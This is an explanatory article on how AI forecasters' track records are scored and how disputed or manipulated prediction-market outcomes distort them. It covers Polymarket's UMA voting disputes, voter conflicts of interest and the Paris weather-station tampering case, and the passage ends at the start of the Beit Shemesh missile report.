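# How manipulated outcomes and a forecaster's own influence distort the track records of AI forecasters

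## How a forecaster's track record is scored and what can go wrong with the outcome

A forecaster's track record is the set of scores that a person or computer program has earned for the probabilities it gave to future events, once it is known which of them happened. The mathematics of these scores comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to a 1950 paper in which Brier looked for a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Economists, psychologists and public forecasting tournaments later adopted the same tools.

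AI forecasters now compete on the same terms. They are typically large language models that receive a question, can often search the news, and return a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents research a question separately, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a statistical step adjusts the final probability.

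A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster may have misjudged it, or the forecast may have been sound, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Only an average over many questions can distinguish misjudgment from chance, and that average is informative only if each question had a definite answer that was recorded correctly.

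### The parts of a forecasting question

An invented example of a forecasting question is "Will the river at Aldbridge rise above four metres before 1 March 2027, according to the readings that the national flood agency publishes for the gauge on the town bridge?" The question specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline. The agency's published readings are the resolution source, which is the document, sensor, price feed or authority named in the question as the basis for settling it. Someone must then consult the source and decide the answer. That decision is the resolution, and the answer entered in the scoring record is the recorded outcome.

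Writing such a question well is harder than it looks. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, asks question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define every term, to prefer numbers that a reliable body publishes regularly, and to provide a fallback in case the source disappears. It also recommends a test that it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant who read the question say definitively whether its criteria had been met? "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does badly on this test, because modern states often fight without declaring war. The Aldbridge question does better, but it has no fallback in case the gauge breaks in January.

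Who decides a question's outcome depends on the platform. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, except for a few important ones, which go to a named person or panel. Prediction markets, where people trade on the answer, use a procedure that traders call an oracle to report the real-world outcome to the market. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous, rather than Yes or No, when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score.

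A recorded outcome can differ from what happened even when nobody has cheated. Metaculus likens the resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text wherever it can. This protects forecasters who read carefully, but a ruling can be faithful to the text and still surprise people who had a different event in mind. Some questions are about what a particular body will announce, but others use the body's figure as an acceptable approximation to the truth, as with an official count of COVID-19 deaths, and that figure may be inexact. Administrators also make mistakes, which is why the site allows itself to resolve a question a second time.

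### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose an AI forecaster gives the Aldbridge question 70%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with Yes coded as 1 and No as 0. The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the river passes four metres and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

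The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 70% for Yes scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the outcome is Yes and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it is No. Some platforms drop the minus sign, which makes higher scores better but doesn't change the ranking.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, provided the report does not affect the event. The table shows the expected scores of four different reports for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%.

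| Report | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Expected Brier | Log if Yes | Log if No | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

A line of algebra shows why this holds for the Brier score. With a belief q and a report p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which is 0.21 here and reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. For a 60% belief, the unavoidable part is larger, at 0.24, as in the worked example in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007).

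Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that awards the probability placed on the correct answer, with higher totals being better. Under this rule, our forecaster would expect a score of 0.58 from honestly reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

A Brier score can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero. A single wrongly recorded outcome can therefore hurt a confident forecaster's score far more under the logarithmic rule. Metaculus, which bases its scores on the logarithm, restricts binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Waghmare and Ziegel add that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters in different orders, even with unlimited data.

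A raw average score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of the 3,427 markets in their pool with a Yes-or-No result had ended in No. A forecaster who knew only that fraction and answered 17% every time would have averaged a Brier score of about 0.14, which looks good next to the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but requires no knowledge of any particular event. For this reason, Ye and colleagues balanced their test set between Yes and No. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) instead measures whether a model improves on the base rate.

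### Market prices as probabilities

Forecasters can also be measured against prediction markets. On Polymarket, one of the largest, traders can buy a token that pays one dollar if an outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. If the token's price is 70 cents, a trader who thinks the outcome has an 80% chance expects to make 10 cents per token by buying, while one who thinks it has a 60% chance has a reason to sell. The price at which buying and selling balance is commonly read as a probability, in this case 70%.

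Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when a market price can be read as a probability. In their first model each trader has logarithmic utility, which means roughly that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) tokens at price π, where a negative number means a sale. Purchases and sales must balance, so if wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different views, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. With other attitudes to risk, the price can differ from the average belief, though usually by no more than one percentage point when beliefs span ten points. The gap is largest at prices near 0 and 1.

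An average belief can be wrong, so it also matters whether prices are calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million sports trades on Kalshi, an American exchange, and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but sharply off as expiry approached. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports that Polymarket tokens bought below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar spent, which is consistent with traders overpaying for unlikely outcomes. That estimate is imprecise, and it becomes a gain of about 4 cents when related contracts are first grouped into events and each event counts equally. Prices are therefore usable as probabilities, but unreliable for very unlikely outcomes.

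Prediction markets are useful for testing AI forecasters because they supply ready-made questions with deadlines and settled answers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* took 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. Alur and colleagues posed questions from 322 markets at five dates each, for a total of 1,610. The market price at the same moment also provides a human forecast to beat. On Alur and colleagues' questions, the market price had an average Brier score of 0.1106, compared with 0.1258 for the AIA Forecaster. However, a model may have seen the answer to a settled question in its training data or in a search result. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) avoids this problem by collecting forecasts on markets that are still open, adding 20 events a day.

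*LLM-as-a-Prophet* defines its market baseline as the probability that a market will resolve to Yes. The word "resolve" matters because markets pay traders according to the resolution. If traders suspect that the ruling may not match the facts, a well-informed price will differ from the probability of the event.

### Two assumptions and three ways they fail

Every track record assumes that the recorded outcome matches the event and that the forecast did not affect the event. Researchers sometimes treat accurate recording as a built-in advantage of markets. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Polymarket questions partly on the grounds that their resolution is independent of any judge and that an external oracle records it. The resolution is independent in the sense that no language model grades the answers, but a person or program must still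 read the criteria and the source, and a mistake in that reading can make the recorded outcome wrong.

The river at Aldbridge can illustrate what goes wrong. Imagine that a careful AI forecaster has given the question 10%.

**The record of a real event can be false.** Suppose the river peaks at 3.4 metres, but driftwood lodged against the gauge makes it transmit 4.6, and the agency publishes that figure. The platform enters Yes, and the forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 when it should have been 0.01. Anyone holding a bet on Yes would have had a motive to put the driftwood there, but the damage to the score is the same if the current did it. An inspector might still recover the true level from marks on the bridge or a second gauge downstream, and the platform could then correct its record.

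**Someone who has bet on an event may change it.** This time the gauge works. An operator at the dam upstream has bet on Yes, and the day before the deadline she opens the gates. The river reaches 4.3 metres as a result, and her own forecast comes true. The source is accurate and the ruling is right, so there is no error to correct. The AI forecaster, which had no part in this, again scores 0.81. On a question with heavy betting, perhaps a good forecaster should allow for interference, but its score then partly measures how well it predicts cheating, which is not the skill a town needs for flood warnings. Metaculus tries to prevent such cases when it selects questions. It asks question writers to imagine stakes high enough to tempt someone to interfere, and to avoid questions on which the interference would be illegal or harmful, with exceptions for matters of wide public interest. The Aldbridge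 question might still be accepted, since its wording doesn't mention a dam.

**An event changed by the forecast itself.** Nobody has bet, and heavy rain is on the way. The AI forecaster publishes 70% a week ahead. The dam's managers read the forecast and lower the reservoir to make room for the water, and the river peaks at 3.7 metres. The forecaster scores 0.49 even though its warning worked. A forecast whose publication changes the probability of the event it is about is called a performative forecast. A better gauge or an honest operator would not help here, because we would still not know what the river would have done if the managers had not seen the forecast. Other performative forecasts move the outcome towards what they predicted, and the score then overstates the forecaster's skill. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions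 with proper scoring rules* that earlier work on scoring assumed forecasts had no such influence. When they do, an honest report may not earn the best expected score.

### What a credential adds to a score

A credential is a public statement, based on a scored record, that a forecaster deserves a given degree of trust. It might be a certificate or a place on a leaderboard that buyers consult. Ye and colleagues observe that people increasingly use forecasting tests to decide which AI agents to trust with open-ended tasks, so scores already serve partly as informal credentials.

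A credential makes more people act on a forecaster's next forecast. It also raises the reward for corrupting the record, since a false entry can win customers as well as a bet. But added trust can distort the score even when everyone is honest. Suppose the Aldbridge forecaster is right that the river has a 70% chance of passing four metres if the dam's managers do nothing, and that a timely release of water cuts the chance to 10%. While the forecaster is unknown, the managers act on its warnings one time in twenty. The river then passes four metres after 67% of its 70% forecasts, and its expected Brier score on them is about 0.22. Once the forecaster holds a credential, the managers act nine times in ten. The river then passes four metres after only 16% of those forecasts, and the expected score worsens to about 0.43, although the forecaster knows as much about the river as before. It could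 announce 16% instead, but the managers might well then leave the reservoir full, which would return the chance to 70%.

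## Disputed rulings on Polymarket: the Ukraine minerals vote and Zelenskyy's suit

Researchers who test AI forecasters on Polymarket questions usually use Polymarket's answers too, so a wrong ruling becomes a wrong entry in the forecaster's record. Most answers are uncontested. When someone disputes one, Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, an outside service in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the correct outcome. Most of these voters are anonymous, and those with more tokens have more voting power.

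### How UMA reaches a ruling

UMA calls its system an optimistic oracle because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. Suppose Polymarket had listed the Aldbridge flood question. Once the agency has published its readings, someone proposes Yes or No and posts a bond, a deposit they can lose if the answer is wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual bond as $750. Others then have a limited time to challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposed answer becomes final and the contract pays out.

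On all but the oldest version of Polymarket's software, a first challenge normally resets the question. The software issues a new request for an answer, and someone makes a new proposal, typically within the hour. This gives a second proposer the chance to correct a careless first one. If someone challenges the new proposal as well, the token holders decide. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed this procedure from blockchain records up to the end of November 2025.

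To vote, holders must stake their tokens, or lock them up as a deposit. They can choose Yes, No, a 50–50 split that pays half a dollar on every Yes or No token, or "too early". If "too early" wins, the question stays open for another proposal. An answer needs 65% of the voting weight to win. Nechepurenko found that the median time from the second challenge to UMA's settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the software version.

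UMA also fines voters who end up in the minority, as the newsletter writer readon explains in *Strange Judges*. The fine depends only on whether a vote matches the majority. In theory this pushes people towards the truth, since the truth is the answer strangers can most easily agree on. But if r is the probability that Yes will win the vote and f is the size of the fine, a No voter expects to lose rf and a Yes voter expects to lose (1 − r)f. Voting Yes therefore has the lower expected fine whenever r is above one half, even for a voter who knows that the river at Aldbridge never reached four metres.

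Nobody can appeal after the vote. Liu and colleagues point out that the winning answer in such a system is correct by definition, so the protocol has no independent standard for judging a ruling false.

### The minerals contract

In March 2025 this procedure produced a plainly wrong answer, in a case that Liu and colleagues use as their opening example. Traders had put about $7 million through a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The rules required an agreement, and public evidence showed that the two governments had not yet reached one. Someone still proposed Yes, the proposal was challenged, and the token holders voted for Yes when they should have voted "too early". The governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline, so the eventual answer should have been No.

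According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), a single participant used 25% of the voting power to get this result. That is short of the 65% needed, so voters with at least another 40% must have sided with it. Their reasons are unknown. They may have had bets of their own or misread the evidence, but the fine gives even a voter with no stake in the outcome a reason to join a bloc that looks likely to win.

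Traders pay attention to such blocs too. Barron's (2026) concluded that the price of a contract concerning Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a Yes vote on the chat service Discord. Anyone who used that price as the human benchmark for an AI's forecast would partly be comparing the AI with rumours about the vote.

Polymarket called the minerals ruling unprecedented and promised new systems and monitoring to prevent a repeat, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. But it refused to refund losing traders, saying the market had not failed. This makes sense if a Polymarket contract is a bet on UMA's ruling, because UMA had ruled and the contract had paid accordingly. Similarly, under its terms of use, which readon quotes, Polymarket "is not responsible for any disputes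 related to the resolution of any Contracts".

A track record can't be based on that view of the contract, because it is supposed to show whether the forecaster understood relations between Washington and Kyiv. An AI forecaster that gave the deal a 5% chance should have received a Brier score of 0.0025. Using Polymarket's ruling raises that score to 0.9025 and the logarithmic score from 0.05 to 3.00. A scorer can correct this, since old news reports show that there was no deal.

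### The suit and the bitcoin sale

Repairs are harder when everyone agrees about the facts and the argument is over words. In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders considered this a suit, while others objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a tie or a matching set, as Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*

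The first answer, on 1 July, was Yes, but after nine days and several challenges the final ruling was No. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. Traders on the Yes side pointed to the news outlets that had called it a suit and accused large UMA holders of rigging the vote. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, replied that there was no evidence of manipulation, and The Defiant also reported that nobody had proved any. In UMA's favour, its voters had decided in May, on an earlier version of the contract, that a similar outfit was not a suit.

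Trading in the contract totaled $242 million, and more than 57% of that came in the last six days, after the contract should have been settled. By then the photographs of the summit were public. Traders were betting on how UMA's voters would rule, and the price was a forecast of that ruling.

An AI forecaster would have faced the same task from the start. Suppose that in early June it assigns an 80% chance to Zelenskyy wearing this kind of jacket, and a 30% chance to the voters then calling it a suit. Leaving other outfits aside, its best forecast of the recorded outcome is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. The 80% is based on evidence about Zelenskyy, while the 30% is a guess about anonymous token holders, for which the May ruling was probably the best evidence. Even Tetlock's clairvoyant could know every detail of the jacket and still not know how the contract ought to resolve.

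A similar dispute arose in 2026 over a date. Strategy, a company formerly named MicroStrategy that held more than 800,000 bitcoins, sold 32 of them between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Polymarket had a contract titled "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?", which closed just before midnight, New York time, on 31 May. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), two successive proposals to resolve the contract as No drew challenges, and the dispute went to a vote.

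The Yes side argued that the contract was about when Strategy sold, and the filing dated the sale to May. Polymarket countered in a note to the voters that neither the company, blockchain data, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale before the deadline, and added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." The ruling was No. One trader lost $500,000, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

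Both readings have some merit. The contract's title mentions a sale but not an announcement, and Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) likewise describes the contract as referring explicitly to when the sale occurs. But the payout cannot wait indefinitely for a company to disclose what it did. A rule that only confirmed sales count would have been reasonable if traders had known about it when they bet. Frances (2026), in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*, reports that Polymarket added the note after the conflict arose, and that traders accused it of moving the goalposts.

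Polymarket's stated policy is that a clarification should not change the fundamental intent of a question. Nechepurenko matched 1,549 clarifications by question creators to the requests for an answer that they concerned, producing 1,711 pairs. In 83% of the pairs, the clarification came after the software issued the request but before anyone proposed an answer. It came between the first proposal and UMA's settlement in only about a tenth of the pairs. The clarification in the Strategy case also came during that period, but the case is too recent to be in these data.

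Late clarifications also cause problems for anyone who builds a test from old contracts. People who made forecasts in May answered the question as it stood then, but a model tested later on the amended page gets a strong hint that the answer is No.

The Strategy ruling would have penalised forecasters who had followed the company closely. Its executive chairman, Michael Saylor, had said on an earnings call that the company would probably sell some bitcoin to pay a dividend. An AI forecaster that gave a May sale 80% on this basis would have been right about the sale but scored 0.64, instead of the 0.04 it would have received from a Yes. The same sale, of 32 bitcoins, resolved versions of the contract with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December to Yes without any dispute.

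In July two investors sued Polymarket over the ruling. According to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026), a Turkish news report, their central argument is that Strategy's own filing shows the sale took place, so No was wrong. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) adds that the suit alleges Polymarket's resolution process is open to manipulation. Even if a court decides what Polymarket owes these traders, people who have copied the market's answer into a test for AI forecasters will still have to decide what to do with it.

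The right response for a scorer depends on whether the ruling was false or the question was unclear. The minerals ruling was false, so the scorer can replace Yes with No. The suit contract has no better answer than UMA's, so it makes sense to leave it out. The Strategy contract could also be left out, but a scorer interested only in the date of the sale could define that as a separate question and enter Yes. Polymarket can't drop a contract, because it is holding the traders' money. Its closest option is a 50–50 ruling, which UMA's voters seldom use.

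Even precisely worded rules can cause trouble if the source they name is wrong. Protos describes a Polymarket market on whether the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The website named in the rules showed more than $3 billion, but according to Protos the figure rested on false claims by the department. Voters therefore couldn't follow both the rules and the facts. Sources also go wrong when someone tampers with an instrument or pressures a reporter.

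### How often disputes occur

Polymarket told the *Wall Street Journal* that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a UMA vote, according to the website of the brokerage Webull. Nechepurenko's data show 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposals, or 1.0%. The two rates differ mostly because the 1.0% includes every challenge, and most challenges lead only to a reset. Token holders vote when the proposal that follows a reset is also challenged. Nechepurenko found 253 such challenges, or 0.14% of all 185,550 questions in the data, which is close to Polymarket's figure.

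| Source | What it counts | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | All challenges | 1,604 | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| Nechepurenko | Challenges after a reset | 253 | 185,550 questions | 0.14% |
| Wen and colleagues | Events with a challenge | 558 | 140,582 events | 0.4% |
| Polymarket, in Webull | Contracts that trigger a vote | not given | all contracts | 0.2% |

The published counts aren't fully consistent. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 decisions from UMA's voting records up to June 2026, far more than 253, and Polymarket's growth in 2026 accounts for only part of the gap. UMA's records may include votes on proposals that a reset had already replaced, but neither paper reconciles the numbers.

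Any rate per contract also gives small and large markets equal weight. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* reports that UMA votes decided 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and that these contracts had attracted more than $1 billion in trading. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes* cites Bloomberg's total of nearly 2,000 for the year. The April disputes over a ceasefire between the United States and Iran involved contracts with more than $170 million in trading, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026). If an AI test selects heavily traded questions about war and politics, its dispute rate will therefore probably be higher than 0.2%.

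Still, most disputes are mundane. In 1,792 of the 3,323 decisions that Liu and colleagues examined, or 54%, the voters ruled that the proposal had come too early. They chose Yes in 823 cases, No in 640, and the 50–50 category in 68. A premature proposal is usually the result of haste, and the voters were right to reject it. The minerals dispute also began with a premature proposal, but the voters accepted it.

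Undisputed answers are harder to assess. Nechepurenko found that on the newest version of the system, 99.9% of first proposals in November 2025 matched the final answer, among those that UMA had settled. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because an unchallenged proposal becomes the final answer and so counts as a match even if it is false. A false proposal on an obscure contract could become final because nobody checked it.

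Wen and colleagues, who also tested language models as arbitrators, gave four models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events and had them guess which were disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports or delayed confirmation, and that the wording plays no decisive role. But the models may have been bad at noticing weak wording, so this conclusion may be too strong. The Strategy case suggests that the two causes work together, since the late filing caused trouble only because the contract's wording left its effect open.

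### Voters who have placed bets

UMA's voters can make a false ruling through an honest misreading or because they stand to gain from it. Osipovich and Kessler investigated these voters for the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2026, in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. Chepkova (2026) summarises their analysis in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. They linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest cryptocurrency wallets (accounts) held more than half of the voting power.

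The 60% figure matters least, though it sounds the most alarming, because a voter can have an account without betting on the disputed contract. The one-in-five figure concerns actual conflicts of interest.

Barron's found a much higher rate in a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA votes had decided over four months. Voters had active bets on 36 of them, or 72%. With a sample of 50, chance could move that figure by about 12 percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap with one in five. The two newsrooms probably differed in the period they covered, how they traced wallets, or what they counted as a dispute.

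In every case that Barron's found, people voted the way they had bet. This doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, since a person who sincerely believes that Zelenskyy wore a suit will both buy Yes and vote Yes. Finding out whether money changed the votes would require comparing voters who had bets with voters who had none in the same disputes. But the agreement undermines Polymarket's description of UMA holders as "an impartial arbiter", which Barron's quotes from the platform's website, because the vote can't serve as an independent check on the market if people always vote the way they have bet.

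A Bloomberg analysis quoted by DeFi Rate found that nine wallets supplied roughly half of the UMA tokens used in votes on Polymarket contracts over three years. These wallets essentially always voted together and on the winning side. A bloc of that size would win nearly every vote whether it was right or wrong, so its record doesn't show how well it judges disputes. DeFi Rate also cites a trader who complained that disputes are often less about what happened than about how the largest blocs will vote.

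Lambur told DL News, in an earlier article, that people with large Polymarket positions in ambiguous markets generally face suspicion. Chepkova reports that UMA.rocks, an organisation of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on contracts he had bet on, and defended this by arguing that the only alternative was "morons" with no conflict of interest.

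Scout's argument has some merit, since people who bet on a subject often know more about it. But a knowledgeable voter could abstain from disputes in which he holds a position. UMA's design also relies on a more general deterrent, because false rulings should damage confidence in UMA and lower the price of the token that voters own. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what a voter can gain on a particular contract, and that it doesn't compensate the traders who lost.

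Polymarket has stressed that votes are rare. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. But DeFi Rate, citing Bloomberg, reports that a plan to improve or replace the UMA process is now on hold.

### A review after the vote

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that would make false rulings expensive for the people who vote for them. It starts from a comparison between what a dishonest group could gain and what it could lose. Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false ruling on a contract. They estimate this from open interest, the total value of the bets still outstanding. Let W be the total stake that voters have committed to the contract. A group needs 65% of the voting weight to control the result, so it must commit at least 0.65W. If it would lose that stake after a false ruling, then cheating cannot pay as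 long as

0.65W ≥ π, or equivalently W ≥ π/0.65.

A contract with $1.3 million in outstanding bets would therefore need at least $2 million in committed stake.

In 24 of the 3,029 challenged Polymarket contracts with usable data (0.8%), the test required a larger stake than all UMA voters combined had at the time, so even full participation would not have been enough. The other 99.2% were not necessarily safe, because the formula only offers protection if someone can take away the stake of a majority that votes for a false answer, and UMA does not confiscate it.

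Open interest measures the money at stake better than trading volume, which counts the same bet again each time it changes hands. Critics of the suit ruling pointed out that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million, while the contract had $242 million in trading volume. That comparison exaggerates the danger of manipulation, because the amount still at stake at the time of the vote could have been much smaller.

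The proposed procedure keeps the bonds, the challenges and the vote. Before each vote, the protocol calculates how much stake the contract needs and offers a reward to voters who commit it. The vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough. Traders receive their money immediately after the result, but the stakes behind the winning answer stay locked for a review period, which Liu and colleagues set at 48 hours in their simulations. During this period, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted second authority. If the authority finds that the ruling was false, the voters who supported it forfeit their stake, which goes towards compensating the traders who lost.

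Voters may commit the same tokens to several contracts, so the protocol must avoid counting one deposit twice. Liu and colleagues give the example of a voter with a stake of 1 and two contracts that each require 0.6. The voter could secure either contract alone but not both, which would require 1.2.

The rewards need not be large. Each voter receives a share of the contract's reward pool in proportion to their stake, and takes part only if that share covers the cost of checking the evidence. Liu and colleagues simulated average costs of 20 cents, $1 and $4 per voter, where 20 cents represents a check with the help of an AI agent and $4 represents about 20 minutes of human work. For 99% of the contracts that had enough stake behind them, the necessary reward pool was at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively, which one forfeited $750 bond would cover. The costs are assumed, and every simulated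 voter who checks the evidence learns the correct answer, so real votes could be more expensive and less reliable.

This procedure would help traders more than it would help anyone scoring forecasters, because the review does not reverse the ruling. In the minerals case, it could have taken the Yes voters' stakes and compensated the traders who bet on No, but Polymarket's recorded outcome would still have been Yes. A scorer would have to look up the second authority's finding and use that instead. The calculation of π also leaves out people who gain outside the market. A company whose AI forecaster needs one more correct answer to win customers could profit from a false ruling without holding any Polymarket tokens.

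The deterrent also depends on somebody appealing every manipulated ruling and on the second authority getting the answer right. Relying on that authority partly brings back the trusted referee that UMA was meant to replace. Kalshi already has such a referee, since the exchange decides its own disputes under rules it has filed with a federal regulator. This avoids votes by anonymous bettors but makes a forecaster's record depend on the exchange's judgment.

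Neither arrangement can supply a correct answer to a question that doesn't have one. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguous contracts from their model, citing the suit and Strategy disputes as examples. A second authority could not fairly confiscate a voter's stake for deciding that a dark jacket and trousers were a suit, because no fact would show the voter to be wrong. For such contracts, Liu and colleagues recommend clearer wording, named sources, cutoff times, rules for unusual cases and timely clarifications, all before settlement. The Strategy contract would have needed only one sentence about late disclosures. The suit contract would have needed a definition of a suit or a named person to decide what counted as one.

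## Tampering with the source: the Paris thermometer and the threatened reporter

In the spring of 2026, Polymarket ran daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. It settled them using readings from a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs and landings. On two evenings in April, the station recorded a brief temperature spike that neighbouring stations did not. Both times, the spike set the day's high and decided the contracts.

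### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

Just before 6 p.m. on 6 April, Polymarket gave 18 °C a 95% chance of remaining the day's high, according to Antena 3's Romanian news report *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*. Within about an hour, the temperature reading had passed 21 °C. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) describes a rise of four degrees in twelve minutes and a drop five minutes later. One user, whose account was less than a month old, had bet $735 on 21 °C and won nearly $14,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*.

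The jump on 15 April was sharper. The temperature had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes, according to station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A trader called xX25Xx had bet that 18 °C would not be the day's high. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports a stake of $119 and a profit of $21,398, which implies a price of about half a cent per token, or a probability of about 0.5%. The two days' contracts drew roughly $1.4 million in total, each with more than double the usual volume.

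Météo-France has confirmed only part of the story that spread online. After its technicians inspected the station and examined the sensor data, the agency filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint was based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but its spokesman declined to give Insurance Journal any details.

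The hairdryer theory that made the case famous was a guess by weather enthusiasts and Polymarket traders, who also suggested a lighter. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the cause was still unconfirmed.

The guess is physically reasonable. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes would raise the reading by several degrees. He also noticed that humidity fell sharply during the second jump. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so a heater would cause such a drop. A mass of warm, dry air would also lower the humidity, but it should have shown up at other stations.

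Physical findings and two isolated jumps within nine days make tampering likely, but they don't identify a culprit. Someone who often buys half-cent tokens will occasionally win by luck, but the French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that xX25Xx's winning bet was 20 times larger than the trader's typical wager, and the trader deleted the account once meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause. Police had made no arrests by late April, according to Clubic, and there appear to be no later reports of an arrest or a charge. France's gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, but its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) presents this as a case about unauthorised gambling, which the regulator had been pursuing since November 2024.

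From 19 April, Polymarket settled its Paris contracts using a station at another airport, Le Bourget. Mealha reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* that Polymarket did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the bets.

### The missile near Beit Shemesh

A month before the Paris readings, Polymarket traders tried to change a newspaper report. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, wrote a short live-blog item saying that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh, about 20 miles west of Jerusalem. The missile injured nobody. Fabian didn't know that Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day.

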